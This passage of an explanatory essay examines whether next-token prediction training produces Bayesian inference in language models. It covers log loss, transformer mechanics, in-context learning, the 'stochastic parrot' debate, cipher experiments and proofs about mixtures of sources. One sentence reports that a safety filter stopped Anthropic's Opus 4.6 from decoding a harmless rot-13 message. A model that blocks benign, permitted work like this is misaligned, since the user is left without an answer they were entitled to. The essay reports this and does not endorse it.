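# Can training on next-word prediction produce Bayesian inference inside a language model?

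## Next-token prediction and the dispute about it

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train them on a single task, next-token prediction. They feed the model text from the web, books and computer code, and adjust it to give a higher probability to what came next in the text. The texts carry no labels for topic, author or truth.

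The next word of a letter depends on whether the writer is angry, and the next line of a patient's notes depends on the illness, whether or not the text has mentioned either yet. A careful forecaster would weigh several possibilities against the words so far and base the forecast on how likely each one is. Statisticians call this Bayesian inference. People disagree about whether next-token prediction can produce it inside a model, given that training rewards only the forecast.

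### Tokens and log loss

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically 50,000 to 200,000 according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens. "Tickled" becomes "tick" and "led", and "echidna" becomes "ech", "id" and "na".

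To predict text well, a model must assign sensible probabilities to continuations that nobody has written before, which a table of word counts can't do. Counting is the obvious method, and it works for pairs of words. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did it by hand in 1948. He opened a book at a random page, read until he found the word he had last written down, and copied the word after it. But counting soon fails for longer sequences, because many reasonable sequences of only a few words don't appear anywhere. When Williamson wrote the notes, Google found no page containing "tickled an echidna".

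A language model's forecast gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. In Barolo's illustration, a model that has processed "The study found that" might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 3% to "students", and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. The training text contains only one continuation, and the log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to it. With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.53 if the text went on with "participants" and 3.51 if it went on with "students". It would be only 0.11 for a token given 90%, but 13.8 for a token given one chance in a million, so the loss is large when a model nearly rules out a token that then appears. No model can reduce its average loss to zero, because writers do not always continue in the same way. The lowest possible average loss is the entropy of the text,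 which is the average loss of a forecaster who has the true probabilities.

"Predicting the next word" sounds like a local task, but forecasts for single tokens also fix a probability for a whole text. By the chain rule of probability,

p(t₁, t₂, t₃) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂),

where the bar means "given", and the pattern continues for texts of any length. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 in turn, it gives the text as a whole 0.1. Logarithms turn the product into a sum: the three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and they add up to 2.30, which is minus the logarithm of 0.1. Lowering the total log loss on a document is therefore the same thing as raising the probability of the entire document. A next-token predictor is, mathematically, a probability distribution over whole texts, and the formal arguments about Bayesian inference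 are arguments about that distribution.

### How a transformer turns a prompt into a forecast

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights.

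The calculation starts from the prompt, the text that a user or a program supplies. The transformer replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers, 12,288 of them in GPT-3) and includes information about the token's position. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector without overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it equals the token's original vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a layer's work in one line,

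h(new) = h(old) + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution,

where h is the residual stream at one position. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Attention is the part that moves information between positions.

Attention computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the match scores into proportions that add up to 1. It then mixes the values in those proportions, applies a linear step to the mixture, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of "bank", which might mean a financial institution until attention adds information from the nearby words "water", "mud" and "fish". Elhage and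 colleagues worked out what a model could do without any layers. It could use only the current token, so it could at best reproduce the frequencies of word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack", and any better prediction would have to come from the layers.

After the last layer, the transformer multiplies the residual stream vector at the final position by a final matrix of weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials to produce the forecast. The forecast depends on the prompt only through that one vector, so the residual stream is a natural place to look for any inference the model carries out. To write text, a program draws a token from the forecast, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

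### Training changes the weights, running changes the activations

Before training, the weights are random numbers and the forecasts are close to uniform. The training software takes a batch of texts, computes the log loss at every position, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. It repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over trillions of tokens. Williamson illustrates the process with a small transformer trained on Shakespeare and prompted with "to be or not". After 200 steps, the continuation was noise. After 1,000, it contained English words and a speaker's name in capitals, and after 2,400 it was a passable imitation of Shakespeare.

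The model's weights stay fixed after training. Only its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes (including the residual stream), change from prompt to prompt.

A model can still get better at a task while it runs by using examples in the prompt, with its weights unchanged. This is called in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish", although only the two examples indicate that the task is to state nationalities. Brown and colleagues measured in-context learning on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as would fit.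 They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one it had met in training. Some researchers now use the term "in-context learning" more broadly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), for example, also counts other ways of learning from context, and contrasts them all with "in-weights learning".

The dispute about Bayesian inference concerns the fast time scale, where the weights are already fixed and any inference has to happen in the activations, between the arrival of the prompt and the prediction. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) explicitly places the inference in the activations. Whether gradient descent resembles Bayesian updating of the weights is a separate question.

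### Latent variables and Bayes' rule

A passenger on a train overhears one side of a phone call and wonders who is on the other end. That person's identity is a latent variable, a hidden quantity that shapes the data (here, the caller's words) but does not appear in them. Suppose 30% of calls on this train line go to family and 70% to colleagues. Those figures are the passenger's prior, the probabilities the passenger assigns before hearing anything.

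Then the caller says "dinner". Suppose that word turns up early in 40% of family calls and 5% of work calls. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the observation if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The product is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120 for family and 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 for a colleague. Rescaling gives 77% and 23%, which are the posterior, the probabilities after seeing the data. If the caller then says "invoice", which turns up in 2% of family calls and 20% of work calls, the old posterior serves as the new prior and the probability of family falls to 26%. (This assumes that the two words occur independently of each other within each kind of call.) The passenger never finds out who the caller was talking to, but can still predict the next word better than someone who has just sat down, by mixing what people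 say to family and what they say to colleagues in proportion to the posterior. Statisticians call this mixed forecast the posterior predictive distribution.

Written text has latent variables too. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene in which someone orders something. The last few words alone would allow "three course menu" to follow, but the scene was set in a bar much earlier in the text. A statistician can say either that the word "bar" directly affects words much later in the text, or that the document has a hidden context that changes the probabilities throughout. Both descriptions can fit the same documents equally well, so it is hard to tell from the text alone what a good predictor of it must contain.

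Xie and colleagues apply the second description to the Einstein prompt. In their account, each document has a hidden "concept", such as the pattern of encyclopedia biographies, which tend to give name, then nationality, then occupation. The prior is how common each concept is among the training documents. The examples in the prompt shift probability towards the concept they share, and the forecast for Marie Curie follows from that concept. Their proof covers an artificial kind of document that is simple enough to analyse, and it assumes the model has fitted the training distribution exactly, so the account is a hypothesis when applied to GPT-3.

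### Base models, assistants and the two answers

A model trained only on next-token prediction is called a base model, and it is not the kind most people use. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that a base model "does not answer you" but continues the pattern, so a question may well lead to more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a second stage that refines the base model. They usually start with instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on base models, points out that the model is still trained to predict tokens at this stage. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the solution to a sum.

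Post-training changes what a language model's probabilities mean. The online explainer *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?* gives the example of a dirty joke whose most likely last word is a swear word. A base model should give that word a high probability. An assistant may give a different punchline, even if the network still contains the information needed to predict the swear word. An argument based on log loss therefore applies directly to base models, but applies to assistants only to the extent that post-training has preserved the relevant mechanisms.

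People disagree about whether next-token prediction can produce Bayesian inference about things the text never states. Some argue that the task is too shallow. Beckmann and Queloz, who reject this "stochastic parrot" view, describe it as the idea that language models match surface patterns of words much as older counting methods did, only on an unprecedented scale. Others argue that predicting well enough requires inference, because eventually the next token depends on something that surface patterns do not reveal. Williamson's example is a proof in a geometry textbook, where a reader who follows the argument can name the missing symbol almost with certainty. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the methodological point that the task that shaped a system does not tell us how the system works.

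The claim that training produces Bayesian inference also comes in several strengths. The weakest version is only that the model's outputs come close to the forecasts of a Bayesian with a suitable prior. A stronger version adds that the posterior, or something equivalent to it, is present and measurable in the model's activations. A still stronger version is that the model uses this quantity, so that altering it inside the network would change the forecast in the way Bayes' rule predicts. Each version can be about small networks trained on artificial data or about large models trained on ordinary text. Each can also be a claim that training may produce inference, that it usually does, or that it must once the loss is low enough. Claims also differ in what the latent variables represent, which might be only the kind of document at hand or might be the world that the document describes.

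## What a model is trained to do and what it does when it runs

The case against inference inside language models often rests entirely on how developers train them. In its bluntest form it has two premises and a conclusion:

- Training rewarded the model only for predicting the next token.
- A system does only what its training rewarded.
- So the model only predicts tokens, and talk of inference is a figure of speech.

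The premise about training is true for a base model. The conclusion that the model "only predicts tokens" can describe either its output or the calculation that produces it. Every language model outputs only a forecast over tokens. That is compatible with Bayesian inference, which is a way of making forecasts. The conclusion is an objection only if it means that nothing like inference happens between the prompt and the forecast.

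### The argument at its best

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Their argument rests more on the training data than on the training task. They argue that languages pair form with meaning, but a language model's training data contain only form. The text it produces therefore has no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind behind it, because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". On this view, a language model joins sequences of words using probabilities of how they combine, and readers supply the coherence because they interpret fluent text as if somebody had meant something by it. The paper also cites experiments in which language models of that period succeeded on comprehension tests because of accidental cues in the questions.

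The experiments are evidence about those models. The argument from form is meant to cover all models that learn from text alone, and it moves too quickly from what the data leave out to what a model of the data must lack. A long list of heads and tails never mentions the coin's bias, yet anyone can estimate the bias from the list. (Whether such an estimate is *about* the coin is a question of meaning and reference, and a separate one.)

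Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistical distribution of words in the public corpus. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question. So is "the Shire" when the prompt is about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, and "little star" when the prompt is "Twinkle twinkle". The model's task is the same each time, although the first prompt concerns a real event, the second a fictional event and the third a line of verse.

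Shanahan concedes that training might produce "emergent mechanisms" if they are the best way to predict accurately, and that models can't just be cutting and pasting their training text, because they sometimes solve reasoning problems that are not in it. Shanahan mainly objects to saying that models "know" or "believe" things, which in this view requires contact with a world against which a system could check its sentences. Reasoning is harder to rule out, because a deduction's validity doesn't depend on what its terms refer to. Shanahan would fully trust a model's deductions only if somebody reverse engineered the model and found a mechanism that was faithful to logic.

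Bayes' rule doesn't depend on subject matter either, so Shanahan's argument is compatible with Bayesian inference and may even give a reason to expect it. If nobody has written a particular prompt before, the corpus contains no frequencies for what follows it, and working out which words are likely to come next may require inferring what kind of text this is.

### Levels of optimisation

Kelsey Piper disputes the premise about training in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 article in the magazine The Argument. When Piper gave the words "who was the president in 1880" to the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire" and more invented history. ChatGPT and Claude would answer the question because they have had post-training, which Piper credits with almost all of the intelligent behaviour users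 see.

A reader objected in a comment below the article that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that nearly all the information is already in the base model. Shanahan had similarly described a fine-tuned model as a slightly skewed model of human text. However much fine-tuning contributes, Piper's reply doesn't support the view that next-token prediction itself produces inference, because Piper accepts the parrot description of base models and denies only that today's assistants are base models.

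Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, responded to Piper in February 2026 by rejecting the other premise, that a system does only what its training rewarded. He says this "confuses levels of optimization". Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem is not thinking about either, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Evolution shaped the monk's thoughts indirectly, by producing brains that learn. Alexander draws on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that brains learn by constantly predicting their next sensory input. A child learns addition partly because it helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child is still doing addition.

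In the analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution, next-token prediction to predictive coding, and the mechanisms that training leaves in the weights to the child's addition. Alexander's example of such a mechanism comes from an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts the next line break. The network represents the number of characters so far as a position on a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and makes comparisons by rotating such curves. Claude is literally predicting the next token here, but the calculation does not resemble a table of which token tends to follow which.

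van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, give an academic version of the same reply. Given "The capital city of the Netherlands is", a model can internally group the words into phrases, although nobody trained it to parse sentences. The grouping emerged because it helps with prediction.

The reply works, but it also counts against arguing that a model does Bayesian inference because of its training goal. Even if the ideal next-token predictor is Bayesian, gradient descent may have found something else that scores nearly as well. Evolution often found substitutes of this kind. For example, it gave humans a taste for sweet and fatty food rather than an understanding of nutrition, and that taste served them well while such food was scarce.

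### Does good prediction require understanding?

Some defenders of language models argue that accurate prediction requires understanding. Williamson compares two texts, each with a token missing. The first is the opening of a 1909 algebra book by Mary Everest Boole, which introduces a monkey called Genius. A reader can make reasonable guesses about the next word but can't be sure of it, so prediction here looks like a statistical game. The second is a geometry proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. It maps the points of a curve to a line, says where the map has a certain technical property, and breaks off after "but not at". From that paragraph alone, a mathematician can tell that the missing token must be the symbol for a point, but not which point. A mathematician who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it is. Williamson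 concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the argument with a detective novel in a conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). The novel has a complicated plot with many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the next word. The culprit's identity is a latent variable throughout the book. *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?* gives a similar example, in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the transcript continues with the professor's original answer. A system would have to be able to do the physics to predict that answer the first time it appears.

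These examples show that next-token prediction can be arbitrarily hard, but it is less clear how much of the possible improvement in prediction requires solving the hard problem. Suppose the novel has six suspects. A predictor that has only kept a list of them gives each a probability of one in six, for a log loss of 1.79. A predictor that has also learned the genre's conventions, such as that the police rarely arrest the right person first, might give the culprit 40%, for a loss of 0.92. One that has worked through the clues might give the culprit 95%, for a loss of 0.05. About half of the improvement here comes from knowing how detective stories tend to go. If the novel is famous, the training text may also contain reviews that reveal the ending, which could let a model predict the culprit without working through the clues.

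So the argument describes what a perfect predictor would need, and trained models are not perfect predictors. Williamson gives the empirical formula, called a scaling law, for how far off they are:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

L is the model's average loss after training, N is its number of weights, and D is the amount of training data. L∞ is the entropy of the text, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to measurements. The last two terms shrink as models and datasets grow, but they are above zero for any actual model. The formula gives only an average, so it does not show which tokens the model still predicts poorly. These could easily include the names of culprits, because reducing the loss on one token of a 100,000-token novel from 0.92 to 0.05 lowers the average loss over the book by less than 0.00001.

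That calculation is somewhat unfair to the argument, because a skill that helps with the last page will often help elsewhere. A predictor that keeps track of what each character knows should do better on dialogue throughout the book. Sutskever also describes an experiment from before transformers existed, in which OpenAI researchers trained a small network to predict Amazon reviews one character at a time. They found a single unit that corresponded to the sentiment of the review. Sentiment affects word choice throughout a review, so tracking it improves many predictions. An imperfect predictor can therefore learn a latent variable without labels, and it seems most likely to do so when the variable matters for many tokens.

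### Traces of the training task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that the training task would still matter once a model is trained, even if the model's mechanisms look nothing like next-word prediction. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-word prediction.) The paper compares language models to humans, who get back pain partly because their body plan evolved for walking on four legs.

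McCoy and colleagues' main example is rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Decoding it is mechanical, so the message's plausibility shouldn't matter. They took 100 sentences from a news service ("Are they now building a bridge of their own?"), made less likely versions by swapping in odd words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and then made very unlikely ones by shuffling the word order. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the very unlikely ones. Its mistakes tended towards more familiar words. For example, it decoded "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users".

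The same thing happened on other mechanical tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it counted letters correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. GPT-4 also did better when the task was more familiar. It scored 42% on translation into ordinary Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% on a rare variant that is no more complicated.

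McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

p(input | output) × p(output).

In a cipher, only one message fits the input, so the first factor should determine the answer regardless of the message's prior probability. But suppose a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, and gives the coded text a probability of 0.9 under the correct message and 0.1 under a wrong message that is 100 times more common in ordinary text. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 10, so the correct message has a probability of only about 8%.

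On this account, GPT-4's errors come from its training, and a Bayesian with a good prior and a poor grasp of the cipher would make the same errors. This resemblance doesn't make GPT-4 a Bayesian, and McCoy and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it computes a prior or a likelihood, only that its behaviour should resemble that of a system that does. Their tests also don't isolate the effect of next-token prediction, because GPT-4 had been through post-training as well. They conjecture that next-token prediction matters more because it is by far the longer stage.

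*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it returned when the tasks were harder, such as sorting a list of words that all started with "i".

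Sweigart's *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (2026) reports that newer models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google all decoded a rot-13 message in April 2026. A safety filter stopped Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from answering. The message, "Can you understand this text? If so, call me by name: Christopher", was ordinary English, which was also the easy condition for GPT-4, so the result doesn't show how these models would do with shuffled sentences.

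AI systems also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics in 2026, but those systems had post-training too, so their success does not isolate what next-token prediction contributed. A small experiment in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows why the two are hard to separate. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on multiplication problems, some with the full working and others with only the answer. After next-token training, a model would sometimes write out the working and get the right answer, and sometimes make a short guess that was almost certainly wrong. Switching to reinforcement learning quickly raised accuracy and made the responses longer, but only if next-token training had already made some progress. The model could already multiply before the switch when it showed its working, but its average score might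 hide this, and a tester who saw only the final model might give reinforcement learning all the credit.

### Four claims about Bayesian inference

Even if the dismissive argument were sound, a system that only predicts tokens might still predict them as a Bayesian would. The stronger claims are about what happens inside the network, and an artificial example helps to distinguish the claims. Suppose each training text is a series of flips of one coin. Half of the texts come from a fair coin and half from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and no text is labeled with the coin used. After three heads, the posterior probability of the biased coin is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125), or 80%. The posterior predictive probability of another head is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5, or 74%.

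The weakest claim is that **the model's predictions match those of Bayesian inference**. After three heads, the model gives heads a probability of about 74%, and its predictions after other sequences are similarly close to the Bayesian ones. Anyone can check this without looking inside the network, but it reveals little about the method, because a network could have memorised the right forecast for every combination of heads and tails in its training data. McCoy and colleagues' account of the cipher errors also describes only behaviour.

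A stronger claim is that **the posterior can be read from the activations**. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a linear map trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activations. Here the probe should return about 0.80 after three heads. With these two coins, that result would not be very impressive, because the posterior can be calculated from the forecast probability of heads, which is always 0.5 plus 0.3 times the posterior. The test is more informative when different posteriors lead to the same forecast for the next token, and distinguishing them only helps with later forecasts.

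A probe can also pick up a quantity that the rest of the network doesn't use, so the claim that **the model uses what the probe reads** needs separate evidence. If the claim is true, altering the activations so that the posterior shifts from 0.80 to 0.20 should lower the model's probability of heads from 74% to 56%.

The strongest claim is that **the internal procedure is itself Bayesian updating**. The network would have to contain something that serves as the prior and something that serves as the likelihoods, and combine them by Bayes' rule. With these coins, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the biased coin by 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4. The network could do this one flip at a time or for all the flips at once. But it could also use a different procedure, such as counting the heads and tails and converting the counts into a posterior with a curve that training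 had fitted to sequences of up to 20 flips. Its forecasts would be right on sequences of that length, a probe could find the posterior, and changing the posterior would change the forecast. After 200 flips the curve might be badly wrong, while multiplying the odds would still give the correct answer.

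## Why the best next-token predictor is a Bayesian one

A mathematical argument supports the weakest of these claims, that a model's predictions match those of Bayesian inference. If every training text comes from a hidden source drawn at random, a Bayesian who knows how common each source is makes the forecasts with the lowest expected log loss. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) presented this argument for neural networks in general in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, and Xie and colleagues extended it to prompts that look unlike the training text.

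### Bayes' rule in the training data

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it many times and writes down the results, but not which coin it was. Each repetition of this makes one training sequence. The coin is the latent variable, θ, and the probability of a sequence x is

p(x) = Σ p(θ) p(x | θ),

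where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. Statisticians call such a distribution a mixture.

Among 100,000 of these sequences, half from each coin, about 8,000 begin with heads, heads, tails. The 0.8 coin produces this beginning with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, so about 6,400 of its sequences have it. The 0.2 coin produces it with probability 0.032, so about 1,600 of its sequences have it. So 80% of the sequences with this beginning (0.128 / 0.160) came from the 0.8 coin. The next flip is heads in 80% of the 6,400 and 20% of the 1,600, or 5,440 out of 8,000, which is 68%.

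Nobody applied Bayes' rule to produce these data. The posterior of 0.8 and the forecast of 0.68 are just proportions among sequences that begin in the same way. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered". In general,

p(next | past) = Σ p(θ | past) p(next | θ, past),

which is the posterior predictive distribution. A learner that matches the proportions after every possible beginning will make Bayesian forecasts, even if it never sees a label for the coin.

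### The cost of any other forecast

Log loss gives a learner a reason to match those proportions. Suppose that after some beginning the next token is x with true probability P(x), and the model gives it probability Q(x). The expected loss is −Σ P(x) log Q(x), which is the same as

−Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)).

The sum without Q is the entropy of P, which no model can change. The sum with Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q, which is the extra loss from predicting with Q when the truth is P.

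KL divergence is never negative because the natural logarithm of any positive number y is at most y − 1. Minus the KL divergence, which is Σ P(x) log (Q(x) / P(x)), is therefore at most Σ P(x) (Q(x) / P(x) − 1), which equals the sum of Q minus the sum of P and cannot exceed zero. The KL divergence is zero only if Q equals P for every token, so the best forecast is the true conditional probability. For data from a mixture, this is the posterior predictive distribution. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) states that, for whole sequences, the expected extra loss summed over all positions is the KL divergence between the mixture and the model's distribution over sequences, which is zero only if the two are identical.

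Here is what four forecasters would pay, on average, for the flip after heads, heads, tails:

| Forecaster | Probability of heads | Expected loss | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the past | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.066 |
| Bets on the likelier coin | 0.80 | 0.667 | 0.040 |
| Uses the add-one rule | 0.60 | 0.641 | 0.014 |
| Averages over both coins | 0.68 | 0.627 | 0 |

Betting on the likelier coin gives a high loss because there is still a one in five chance that it is the wrong coin. The add-one rule forecasts heads with probability (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). It is Bayesian too, but for a bag in which every bias between 0 and 1 is equally common. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives the version for any number of tokens, which adds one to the count of each. So a learner also has to get the right prior from its training data. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source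 Structure*, work with the same two coins and calculate that over 256 flips, a Bayesian with the right prior has a total loss 2.290 bits lower than one who uses the add-one rule (a bit is 0.693 in the units of the table). Small transformers trained on the two kinds of bag differed by 2.293 bits.

The Bayesian forecaster has the lowest loss on average, but not on every sequence. If heads, heads, tails is followed by heads, the Bayesian has given the whole sequence a probability of 0.054, while a forecaster who ignores past flips has given it 0.0625 and so has a lower total loss. Averaged over all sequences, the Bayesian's loss is 0.693 on the first flip and 0.627, 0.593 and 0.568 on the next three, and it keeps falling towards 0.500, the average loss of a forecaster who knows which coin it is. After heads, heads, tails, ignoring the past gives an expected loss of 0.693 on the next flip. Of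 this, 0.500 comes from the randomness of the flip, 0.127 comes from not knowing which coin it is, and 0.066, the only part that training can remove, comes from ignoring the earlier flips.

### Learning to update by predicting

Ortega and colleagues, then at DeepMind, wrote about meta-learning, in which a system trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Their training procedure draws a source, generates a sequence from it, adds up the log loss, adjusts the weights, then clears the network's memory and repeats with a new source. The weights carry over between sequences, so they can usefully store only what the sequences have in common, such as how often each kind of coin turns up. Information about the current coin has to be in the activations. Ortega and colleagues call the Bayesian update "amortized", meaning that the heavy computation happens during training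 and the trained network goes directly from past observations to a forecast.

To illustrate this, they trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, on sequences of ten flips from coins of unknown bias. In theory the memory needs to hold only the numbers of heads and tails so far, because their order doesn't affect the forecast. When they plotted the network's memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a lattice that closely resembled the grid of possible counts. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) extended this work to several prediction and gambling tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They found that the trained agents and the Bayes-optimal ones behaved alike, and that one kind could approximately simulate the other.

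### Prompts that are unlike the training text

Unlike the flips of a given coin, the words in a document depend on each other. Xie and colleagues therefore generated their artificial documents from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities, and at each step emits a token that depends on the current state. Each document's hidden concept determines the probabilities of moving between states, so the training text is a mixture of hidden Markov models.

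A prompt made of examples differs from the documents used in training. After "Albert Einstein was German", a biography would probably go on to his occupation, but the prompt jumps to Mahatma Gandhi. The Bayesian calculation therefore treats the prompt as a very unlikely document, and it isn't obvious that the posterior will settle on the concept the examples share.

Xie and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions. The proof compares the concept behind the prompt with each rival. Every further example multiplies the odds of a rival by some factor, and if that factor is below 1 on average, the odds shrink exponentially. Suppose that the words within an example halve a rival's odds, while the unnatural jump between examples can raise them by a factor of up to 1.5. The combined factor is at most 0.75, and after 20 examples the rival's odds are down to about 0.3% of what they were.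 If the jump could triple the odds, there would be no guarantee. Their condition, which they call distinguishability, is that for every rival concept

Σ KLⱼ > ε(start) + ε(delimiter).

The left side is the KL divergence between the right forecasts and the rival's, summed over the tokens of one example. The right side bounds the misleading evidence that comes from starting a new example and from the separator between examples, such as a line break. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, because they add terms on the left and none on the right. Since the sum includes every token in the example, the names in the Einstein prompt count as evidence about the task, as well as the nationalities.

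The theorem also assumes that the prompt's concept is one of the training concepts, that the separator does not strongly favour any concept, and that the prompt is not impossible under its own concept. Under these assumptions, as the number of examples grows, the model's most likely answer becomes the truly most likely answer. The theorem guarantees only the top answer, so the model's probabilities could still be wrong. For concepts too similar to distinguish, weaker theorems give an error bound that shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of each example. A Stanford AI Lab post describes in-context learning on this account as "locating" a concept that the model acquired in pretraining.

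In the experiment that accompanies the theorem, Xie and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) on 1,000 documents from five concepts, about 10 million tokens in total. In-context accuracy rose with both the number of examples and their length. Accuracy did not improve with more examples when all the training documents came from one concept, when the documents moved between tokens at random, or when the prompts used concepts absent from the training data. A Bayesian would also fail to adapt in these cases. With only one concept there is nothing to infer, and a concept with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero however many examples the prompt contains.

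In another of their experiments, the model that predicted documents better was worse at in-context learning, although the argument from log loss might lead one to expect the two abilities to go together. On documents with a 50-token vocabulary, a 16-layer transformer reached a loss of 1.33 on held-out text and answered 85% of prompts correctly. An LSTM had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but answered 96% correctly. They suggest that LSTMs may do well because LSTMs resemble hidden Markov models.

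### What the argument assumes

The coin data are a mixture by construction, but for ordinary text a mixture is only one possible description. The assumption that text is a mixture is trivially true if the latent variable can be the entire document. The prior is then how often each document occurs, the posterior rules out every document that doesn't match the text so far, and the forecast is the share of the remaining documents that continue with each token. This is Bayesian inference, but it is also a lookup table. The mixture is only interesting if its latent variables are much simpler than documents and many documents share them. De Finetti's theorem guarantees a mixture over simple sources when the order of the items doesn't matter, but in text it usually does.

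Ortega and colleagues show that something like a mixture can also arise from a single endless stream of data. A learner with finite memory must keep returning to at least one of its memory states. The stretches between returns act as separate training sequences, and the latent variable for each is the state the source was in when the stretch began. They call this spontaneous meta-learning and warn that it is hard to control what the system learns from it.

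The argument also assumes unlimited data. If only one training text begins with a particular ten words, the lowest possible training loss comes from giving its eleventh word a probability of 100%, which is memorisation. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, work out how much data would be enough in a simpler setting. Their model predicts numbers from pairs of inputs and outputs, under squared error instead of log loss, and it is a simplified transformer whose attention weighs all examples equally. They split its error into the "Bayes gap", which is its distance from the Bayesian forecast, and the uncertainty that remains even for the Bayesian, much like the 0.066 and the 0.127 for the coins. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the expected Bayes gap is at most

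m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N.

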